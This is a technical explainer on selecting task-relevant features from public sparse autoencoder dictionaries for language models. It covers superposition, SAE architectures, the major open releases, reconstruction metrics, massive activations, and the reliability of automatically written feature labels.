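# Choosing task-relevant features from public sparse autoencoder dictionaries for language models

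## Sparse autoencoders and the selection problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, here a language model, into a sum of learned directions called features. An SAE learns thousands or millions of features but uses only a few dozen or a few hundred for any one word. The full set that one SAE learns at one place in one model is called a dictionary. Researchers care about features because many match something a person can name, such as Korean text, legal language or a bug in code.

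Several organisations publish dictionaries, so someone who wants to flag toxic comments or make a model write more formally can download one instead of training their own. The hard part is finding the features relevant to the task, because a dictionary contains far more features than anyone can read through and was not trained for either task.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, an activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the main such vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then adds two updates to it: one from an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which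 transforms each token's vector separately. After layer ℓ the residual stream is therefore a running total,

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (a_k + m_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding and a_k and m_k are the attention and MLP outputs of layer k. This way of looking at the transformer goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector is 512 numbers long in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and much longer in large ones.

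Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. In an MLP, each number is the output of a neuron, and some neurons have a clear meaning, but most do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the residual stream, individual numbers are even less likely to have a clear meaning, because nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinates. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the numbers entirely but leave the model's outputs the same.

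The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this seldom matters for rare features because they seldom occur together.

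Whether superposition explains what happens in large models is still open, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues themselves give an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. A model with one on-off neuron receives four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Finding readable features with an SAE is therefore a reason to study directions rather than neurons, but it does not prove superposition.

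Neuroscientists in the 1990s used sparse coding to decompose natural images, and in 2023 two papers a few weeks apart applied the same mathematics to language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained dictionaries mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues studied 4,096 features in detail from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists some of these features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method also works on a model of commercial size, which had been unclear. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, although 65%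 of the features in the largest never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, followed within weeks with 16 million features on GPT-4. Public SAE suites for open models came soon after.

### How an SAE computes its features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h, with n numbers, into M feature activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

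f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. The dictionary's width, M, is much larger than n. Row i of W_enc determines how strongly feature i responds to h. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The activation function σ sets most of the M feature activations to zero. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero. The dictionary's L0 is the average number of features that fire per token.

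Training adjusts the weights over billions of tokens to make a loss small. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, leaving out optional extra terms, it is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty that grows as more features fire or as they fire more strongly, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. Three activation rules are common, and each produces sparsity differently. Here, zᵢ is the encoder's output for feature i before the rule applies.

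- ReLU keeps zᵢ if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. Here S is the L1 norm, the sum of all the activations. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps and so gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The L1 norm has a side effect: it also penalises the size of activations that ought to be large, and so shrinks them.
- TopK keeps the k largest values of zᵢ and sets the rest to zero. Because the rule fixes the number of active features, Gao and colleagues need no penalty for sparsity and train on reconstruction error.
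- JumpReLU keeps zᵢ unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θᵢ, which the SAE learns separately for each feature, and otherwise gives zero. Here S is the count of active features itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round the missing gradient by estimating how the *average* loss would change as a threshold moves.

The choice of activation function matters to someone who wants only a few features. Under TopK, whether a feature fires depends on how every other feature scored on that token, so computing one feature requires computing them all. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained with TopK and then switched to a JumpReLU rule with one shared threshold, which let it compute each feature independently.

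### A worked example

Suppose activation vectors have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, all biases are zero, and every JumpReLU threshold is 1.7. For an activation of (1.2, 1.6), feature 3 gets 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, which passes the threshold. Features 1 and 2 get 1.2 and 1.6, which are below the threshold, so JumpReLU sets them to zero. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the activation exactly. The table includes two more tokens.

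| Token | Activation h | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Feature that fires | Reconstruction ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | 1, at strength 2 | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 1.6 | 2, at strength 2 | (0, 2) |
| C | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 3, at strength 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |

Three features fit into two dimensions because only one is active at a time. The 1.6 that feature 2 receives from token C is interference, and the threshold removes it.

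Plain ReLU reconstructs token C poorly. With zero biases, all three features fire and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct size. Lowering every encoder bias to −1.6 stops features 1 and 2 from firing, but feature 3 then fires at 0.4 instead of 2, and the reconstruction shrinks to (0.24, 0.32). Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for a threshold because of this same trade-off, in which ReLU either allows false positives or underestimates the true ones. TopK with k = 1 gives the same results as JumpReLU on these tokens, but on a faint activation such as (0.3, 0.4), TopK still fires feature 3, at 0.5, while JumpReLU fires nothing.

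### Features are not concepts

Here, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as toxicity or French text, and a feature is a unit that the SAE learned. Usage varies in the field. Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects its expression. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the features that a model is thought to have.

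The gap between the two shows up even in the toy dictionary. Suppose tokens A and C come from French text and token B from English. The dictionary rebuilds all three activations perfectly with one feature each, so the loss is as low as one feature per token allows. But no single feature fires on both French tokens and not on the English one. A user who wants to detect French text would need features 1 and 3 together, and nothing in training would have pushed the SAE towards a single French feature.

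The training loss for full-scale SAEs also isn't specific to any task. It contains a reconstruction error and a sparsity term, computed on general text. Cunningham and colleagues remark that their training "does not emphasize any particular task", and Bricken and colleagues point out that training also doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception, because a few of its SAEs were fine-tuned with an extra term that compares the model's normal predictions with those it makes when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This term favours directions that matter for predicting text in general, rather than for a particular task.

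A better loss also doesn't guarantee more meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything by placing a feature at every possible activation, but would have no structure worth studying. Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but they still aren't unique. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and data but different random seeds often share fewer than half their features. Frequent, clear features tend to recur more than rare ones, which is inconvenient for users with niche tasks.

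### Probes, steering and the selection problem

Two simpler tools do the jobs people want features for. To detect a concept, one can train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's activations. It computes a score w·h + b, where w and b are fitted to examples that a person has labelled as having or lacking the concept. In the toy case, w = (1, 0) and b = −0.6 give tokens A, B and C scores of 1.4, −0.6 and 0.6, and a positive score means French. The probe has the same direction as feature 1, which misses token C only because its threshold cuts off the token's value of 1.2 along that direction.

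Like a linear probe, an SAE feature is a linear score on h, up to its activation rule, but it isn't fitted to labels. Choosing a feature for detection amounts to choosing a ready-made probe from a very long list.

To change what a model does, one can steer it: add a direction to the activation while the model runs,

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The direction d may be a feature's decoder direction, the weights of a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. With an SAE one can also clamp a feature, forcing its activation to a chosen value c, which comes to the same thing with α = c − fᵢ(h). Setting c to zero removes the feature.

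The selection problem is to find, in a dictionary of M features, the few features, perhaps only one, that serve a given task. Reading them all is impractical, since at a minute each, a dictionary of 1,048,576 features would take nearly nine years of full-time work. Running the model on a relevant text and checking which features fire narrows the field, but in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs an average of up to about 300 features still fired per token, and most of those concern grammar, topic, format or other aspects of the token.

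A feature can be relevant to a task in two ways. It is relevant for detection, as in a toxicity filter, if its firing is good evidence that the concept is present. It is relevant for control, as in adjusting writing style, if changing its activation changes the model's behaviour in the intended way.

Templeton and colleagues test separately what a feature detects and whether it affects the model's behaviour. One of their features fired on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python code and on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in English prose. It also fired on other mistakes, such as division by zero. They note that these observations do not show that the feature affects behaviour, so they also intervened on it. When they gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. With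 faulty code and the feature clamped to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

A filter needs a feature that is both accurate, firing only on its target, and complete, firing on every instance of it. Even if this feature fires only on code errors, it may not fire on all of them, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features cover other kinds of error. They found completeness harder to measure than accuracy.

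To test whether a feature controls a behaviour, Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it changes anything else. The answers can differ when other features carry the same information, since removing the feature may then have no effect even though activating it produces the behaviour.

A feature might also pass one kind of test and fail the other because detection depends on the encoder row and its threshold, while steering uses the decoder direction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the encoder and decoder directions to be identical because they thought the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Lieberum and colleagues start them off equal and let them diverge during training. Even a direction that tracks a concept perfectly may carry information that the later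 layers never use. Barez and colleagues find the same weakness in linear probes, where high accuracy shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

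## What the public dictionaries contain

A user has to choose a dictionary before choosing features. Most people pick a published one because training a full suite takes so much computation and storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2.

### The main releases

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, the first large open suite of SAEs, in 2024. It has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different L0 values are counted separately. Within months, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, which has 256 SAEs for a single Llama model. A quarter of these are transcoders, SAE variants that predict an MLP's output from its input.

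Both suites mainly cover base models, which have learned only to predict text. Chat models, also called instruction-tuned models, are trained further to follow instructions and are usually the ones people want to monitor or steer. The newer suites cover them better. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, pairs every base-model dictionary with a chat version, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. In the same announcement, the team said it had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, which covers seven Qwen models. A month later another Alibaba group described dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

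In the table, K stands for 1,024 features and M for 1,024K.

| Release | Models | Base or chat | Layers and sites | Widths | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Base, plus three layers of 9B chat | 2B and 9B: all layers; residual stream, attention, MLP. 27B: three layers, residual only | 16K and 64K (2B), 16K and 128K (9B), 128K (27B); up to 1M at selected layers | Several per width | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text |
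| Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All 32 layers; residual stream, attention, MLP | 32K, 128K | 50 | SlimPajama, an open text collection |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | All layers; residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K, 256K; also 64K and 1M at four layers (1M for residual only) | 10, 100; at the four layers 10, 50, 150 | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chats for the chat versions |
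| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B | All layers; residual only | 32K, 64K, 80K, 128K, depending on model | 50, 100 | In-house pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Chat | 1.7B and 4B: all layers; residual stream, attention, MLP. 8B: layers 0–8, residual only | 16K and 64K (1.7B), 16K (4B), 64K (8B) | 80 and 160 (1.7B), 80 (4B), 160 (8B) | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |

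A dictionary for a chat model can be trained on text other than chat. He, Wang and colleagues ran chat models on educational web pages, whereas McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two open datasets and had the Gemma models write the replies. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text and found that it did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect this is because its training data was mostly English.

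For the two Qwen models whose names end in A3B, the 32K dictionaries have an L0 of 50 and the 128K dictionaries have an L0 of 100. Because width and L0 change together, a user who finds a better feature in the wider dictionary can't tell which of the two helped.

Many smaller releases from 2025 and 2026 cover other models, often at only one layer. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing features, lists dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for Qwen 3.5 and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* adds two Llama models. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers 131,000 features at layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B, and Chanin's *Olmo 3 7B SAE* offers 65,000 at layer 16. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B with 43,008 features each, but publishes labels for only 50 per layer,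 about 0.1%.

### From download to dashboard

The download consists mainly of the two weight matrices and the bias vectors, plus the thresholds if the dictionary uses JumpReLU. A configuration file contains the settings needed to use them. The download doesn't include the language model, and for the large suites the labels and example texts are on Neuronpedia. Each Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3-8B has two matrices of 4,096 by 65,536 numbers, which take up about 2.1 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The dictionaries for all 36 layers contain about 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

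Developers usually rescale the activations to a standard size during training. Lieberum et al., McDougall et al., and He, Shu et al. adjust the finished weights to undo this, so users can feed in the model's activations unchanged. He, Shu et al. also replace their TopK rule with a threshold after training, which lets users compute one feature without the others, whereas Qwen-Scope keeps TopK.

The Python library SAELens can load most of these dictionaries with one line of code. Its function `SAE.from_pretrained` takes the names of a release and a dictionary within it. The SAELens documentation uses the example of `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`, where "pt" means the base model and "res" the residual stream. The user then runs the language model, records its activations at that layer, and passes them to the SAE.

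Small mismatches between published dictionaries and the code for loading them are common. According to the SAELens migration guide, the library's loading function has returned only the SAE since version 6. The sample code that McDougall and colleagues give for the Gemma 3 4B chat model is still written as if the function also returned a configuration and firing statistics. The sample also tries to load layer 12, but their technical paper lists only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the folder it uses. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) describes a manual patch to load a Qwen2.5 dictionary whose configuration followed a different version of the format. Before interpreting a loaded dictionary's features, it's worth checking that the dictionary reconstructs activations well.

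Neuronpedia adds dashboards that help people interpret features. Each dashboard shows the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, one or more labels (usually written by a language model), how often the feature fires, and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The token lists come from multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, so they show the feature's direct effect on the next token but not its effects through later layers.

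On Neuronpedia, one label for feature 4106 in a layer-53 dictionary for the Gemma 3 27B chat model is "an open-weights model". A second label, generated by a different language model, describes tokens where the model is talking about itself. The feature fires on 0.118% of tokens, or about one in 850, in a sample of real chats. It promotes "openly", "publicly" and words for "freely" in Russian and French, and suppresses "opening", "opened" and the Chinese for opening something. These tokens fit the first label, but the second is more relevant to someone looking for a feature that detects self-reference. The user can't tell from the token lists and labels which description is right, and so has to test the feature on new text.

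Neuronpedia also lets users search more than 50 million features by label or by entering a text, and steer a model with a chosen feature at an adjustable strength. Some releases don't support all of these functions. At the time of writing, Chanin's dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Olmo 3 don't support search by text.

### The size of the search

Qwen-Scope has two dictionaries for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, one with an L0 of 50 and one with an L0 of 100. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, for a total of 2,359,296 across the layers at each L0. At an L0 of 50, up to 1,800 features fire on each token across all the layers.

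Gemma Scope 2 offers more choice at a single layer. At each of the four layers they cover most fully, McDougall and colleagues provide twelve residual-stream dictionaries, one for each combination of four widths and three L0 values. These contain about 4.2 million features in total, though many probably overlap, since all twelve dictionaries represent the same activations.

Users narrow the search by choosing a layer, site, width and L0. The layer determines what information the features can reflect. A filter at layer 20 can't use anything the model computes in later layers, and steering at layer 20 affects only the layers after it. Feature numbers are specific to each layer, so feature 500 at one layer is unrelated to feature 500 at the next. Qwen-Scope numbers its layers from 1, while the Gemma suites and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs start from 0. For work that doesn't trace computations through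 the whole model, McDougall and colleagues recommend the four layers with the wider range of settings, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

Features from a residual stream dictionary describe everything the model has accumulated so far, while those from an attention or MLP dictionary describe only one layer's contribution. The residual stream is therefore the natural first choice for detection, but an attention or MLP dictionary can show where a piece of information enters. The same site name can refer to different activations. Both Gemma suites use the attention output before the final matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and He, Wang and colleagues use it after. A decoder direction from a Gemma attention dictionary therefore can't simply be added to the residual stream for steering.

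Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same L0 and can have more specific features. In Llama Scope's 128K dictionary, He, Shu and colleagues found a feature that fires only on Brexit, while the closest match in the 32K dictionary covers historical movements in general. A higher L0 also improves reconstruction, but gives the user more active features to sort through on each token. McDougall and colleagues suggest a width of 64K or 256K and a medium L0, between 30 and 60, for most tasks.

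McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with the Matryoshka method, which rewards the first part of a dictionary for reconstructing activations without the rest. In the dictionaries they checked, low-numbered features fired much more often than high-numbered ones, so someone looking for a broad property might start with the lowest numbers.

### Measures of reconstruction quality

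Developers report two main measures of how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E means the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Some papers report the variance explained instead, which is 1 − FVU.

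The second measure is the added language-model loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the developer replaces the activation with its reconstruction. For Llama Scope's 128K dictionary at layer 15, the loss rises by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens falls by about 15%.

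FVU and added loss can disagree because some errors affect the model's output more than others. Lieberum and colleagues found a similar FVU at all three sites, but a larger added loss for the residual stream. They reason that later layers get all their information from the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it.

Definitions also differ between suites. To calculate variance explained in Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues divide the squared error by ‖h‖², the squared length of the activation, instead of its squared distance from the average. In the toy dictionary from the previous section, with plain ReLU and biases of −1.6, each of the three reconstructions has a squared error of 2.56, and each activation has a squared length of 4. By the Llama Scope formula, the dictionary explains 1 − 2.56/4 = 36% of the variance. By the usual formula, its FVU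 is 1.8, so it does worse than guessing the average every time.

### Massive activations

An SAE can also score well while reconstructing activations badly. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that these values put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well almost regardless of how it reconstructs the rest.

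Suppose the direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. Then

FVU (total) ≈ (1 − w) × FVU (everything else)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, "everything else" is only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this model failed to reconstruct 33% of that 0.11%, or about 0.04% of the total variance, so by the usual measure they explain 99.96% of the variance.

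Delisle and Tan also checked the public suites and found that the median FVU outside the dominant direction is 1.02–1.05 times the total in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 times in Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 times in Qwen-Scope. The Qwen-Scope figure mostly reflects extremely large activations, which the Qwen team left out of training. When Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme 0.8% or so from their test, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Qwen-Scope features should therefore describe ordinary tokens reasonably well but extreme tokens poorly. The Qwen team doesn't give its cutoff, so users have to set their own.

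The dominant direction also interferes with choosing features by their effect on the model. Delisle and Tan set one feature at a time to zero in their own SAEs and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose. In five of the ten models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained with a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Many different combinations of features can rebuild the same dominant direction, so each training run learns a different combination.

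One remedy that needs no retraining is to drop from the ranking every feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan did this, they removed less than 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the top 50 then had a counterpart. Ignoring the first token is simpler, but it works only for some models. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two Gemma 2 models didn't have the ranking problem to begin with.

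### Reconstruction and usefulness

Even an accurate measure of reconstruction is an average over all tokens and everything the activation contains, so a concept that appears on one token in 10,000 hardly affects it. If a dictionary did no better than predicting the average activation on the tokens with that concept, but reconstructed all other tokens perfectly, its FVU would be only about 0.0001 (assuming both groups of tokens vary about equally). Both Gemma Scope papers acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 benchmark, SAEBench, in which a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably improve concept detection or the readability of features.

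Their own experiments also support this. They trained new SAEs with the dominant direction removed, which reduced the error on everything else by up to 33.9%. They then used the 20 most informative features from each SAE to classify texts in four standard tasks, including film-review sentiment and news topics. For every model, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

With steering, the reverse happened, and results changed while the dictionary and its reconstruction error stayed the same. In a test of whether changing five features could switch a model between "is" and "are", the original importance ranking had a success rate of 0% on Pythia-1.4B. Excluding the features aligned with the dominant direction raised it to 31.9%. The gains on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B were much smaller, at 9.0% and 4.2%. This is a modest success for steering, but it shows that the choice of features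 can matter even when reconstruction doesn't change. Reconstruction scores are useful for rejecting a broken dictionary but much less useful for choosing between two that work.

How often a feature fires is a better guide to whether a person will understand it than the dictionary's width or L0. McDougall and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description predicted where the feature fires. In dictionaries for the Gemma 3 1B base model, rarer features scored slightly higher, while changing the width or L0 made little difference. The team also added a training penalty on features that fire very often. When this penalty was strong, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens.

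Rare features are harder to check, however. One Neuronpedia page shows a feature that promotes "Dashboard" and its variants and fires on 0.003% of tokens. The page's sample has 24,576 texts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so at that rate the feature fires fewer than a hundred times. A user with a few thousand tokens of test data would probably never see it fire.

### Using base-model dictionaries on chat models

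Many dictionaries exist only for a base model, and people often use them on the chat version anyway. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* uses a base-model dictionary on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, although Gemma Scope has a dictionary of the same width for the chat model at that layer.

Direct tests suggest that dictionaries trained on a base model also work on its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues had the Gemma 2 9B chat model write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and on the chat model. The base-model dictionaries added only slightly more loss than the chat-model ones. He, Shu and colleagues ran their base-model dictionaries on about 4,000 conversations with the Llama 3.1 8B chat model and saw no significant deterioration except at the last layer. At layer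 15 the added loss was lower than on the base model (0.090 against 0.162), though they warn that this may be because chat text is less sensitive to errors in the activations.

The FVU results for Gemma were less favourable than the loss results. Lieberum and colleagues hypothesise that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and also adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, a base dictionary could add hardly any loss and still lack a feature needed for a task that concerns chat behaviour, such as refusing a request.

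Gemma 3 has chat dictionaries, so there is little reason to risk using the base ones on a chat model. McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries by continuing to train the base ones on chats. Each chat feature started as the base feature with the same number, so a user can compare the two to see what changed.

Both transfer experiments used the developer's own chat version of a model, so someone who has fine-tuned a model on medical notes, for example, would have to measure the reconstruction error on their own data. The error is also worth checking on long texts. He, Shu and colleagues trained their dictionaries on passages of 1,024 tokens. Towards the end of documents eight times as long, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and 55 features fired per token instead of 50.

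## How feature labels are written and how often they are right

Almost every label in a public dictionary is a language model's guess, based on a handful of texts on which the feature fires. Users search these labels to find features, so it matters how the labels are written and how many are right.

### The standard pipeline

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Bricken and colleagues applied it to SAE features later that year. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to millions of features across several models and types of SAE. The method has four steps.

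1. Run the language model and the SAE over a corpus, and record how strongly each feature fires on each token.
2. For each feature, keep the texts with the highest activations.
3. Show these texts to a second language model, the explainer, with the activations marked, and ask what they have in common.
4. Store the answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, as the feature's label.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia used GPT-4o-mini as the explainer for Gemma Scope, with 36,864 segments of 128 tokens (about 4.7 million tokens) from the Pile, a large open text collection. The corpus size varies by dictionary, and Neuronpedia lists 24,576 segments for an MLP dictionary at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B.

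In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) reproduced Neuronpedia's procedure and gave the explainer model the five sentences with the highest activations for each feature. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires about 4,700 times in the Gemma Scope corpus, so its label is based on a tiny and unrepresentative part of its activity.

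Pipelines also differ in how they present the examples. The older format, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, follows OpenAI's original and lists each token with its activation. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, instead puts markers around the strongly activating tokens and leaves the text readable. A newer format, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, shows 24 tokens around the strongest activation and adds the ten tokens the feature promotes most. It includes few instructions and relies on a more capable explainer model to work out the pattern.

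A feature's label can change with the model that writes it and the format used. Neuronpedia stores three labels for feature 9408 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote "statements discussing the limitations and explanations of scientific models and mechanisms". Two Gemini models, using the newer format, wrote "followed by 'explain'" and "phrases introducing explanations". Someone searching for scientific reasoning would probably find the first label and miss the other two. The three labels for feature 11515 in the same dictionary agree much better, since all concern the word "label" or labelling.

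Some features have no label. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 features from a 16K dictionary for Gemma 3 and found labels for 113. One small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote all 113.

Checking labels costs more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B. The labels cost about $5, and scoring how well they predicted where the features fired cost about $45. At the same rates, a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $150 to label and $1,400 to score.

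### What the strongest examples leave out

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of wrong labels on Neuronpedia. One is the default label for feature 1943 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The label is right that the feature responds to code but wrong about which kind. A text written to fit the label, about a button in an HTML template, didn't activate the feature, while a text about the core library of the Dart programming language gave an activation of 135.54.

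The second is feature 31936 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which GPT-5 labelled as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" gave an activation of zero, while a list of film titles containing the word "Hates" gave 12.44. GPT-5 probably saw "Hates" in the examples and assumed the feature responded to its grammatical form. These results show that the label is much too general, but one text per label is weak evidence, and the list can't show whether the feature needs a film title or only the word "Hates".

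Both successful texts also activated their features more strongly than Neuronpedia's recorded maximums, which were 80.589 for the Dart feature and 2.969 for the "Hates" feature. The strongest examples in a corpus of a few million tokens can therefore be far below a feature's highest possible activation.

A label based on a feature's strongest activations can also fail to describe its weaker ones. Suppose a feature fires at 80 on Dart and at 10 on many other kinds of code. The five strongest examples would all contain Dart, so the label "Dart code" would fit them. But a user who counted every activation above zero as a detection would get false alarms on other code. Bricken and colleagues reduced this risk by including some examples with lower activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate many activating passages on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the description) to 3 (cleanly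 identified by the feature). They had picked these features because they were straightforward to interpret, so the ratings don't apply to a typical feature.

A single label also fits badly when a feature has several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method for generating several descriptions of each unit. For a unit in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, PRISM's descriptions cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. A one-phrase label would have to omit some of these or be vague enough to cover them all.

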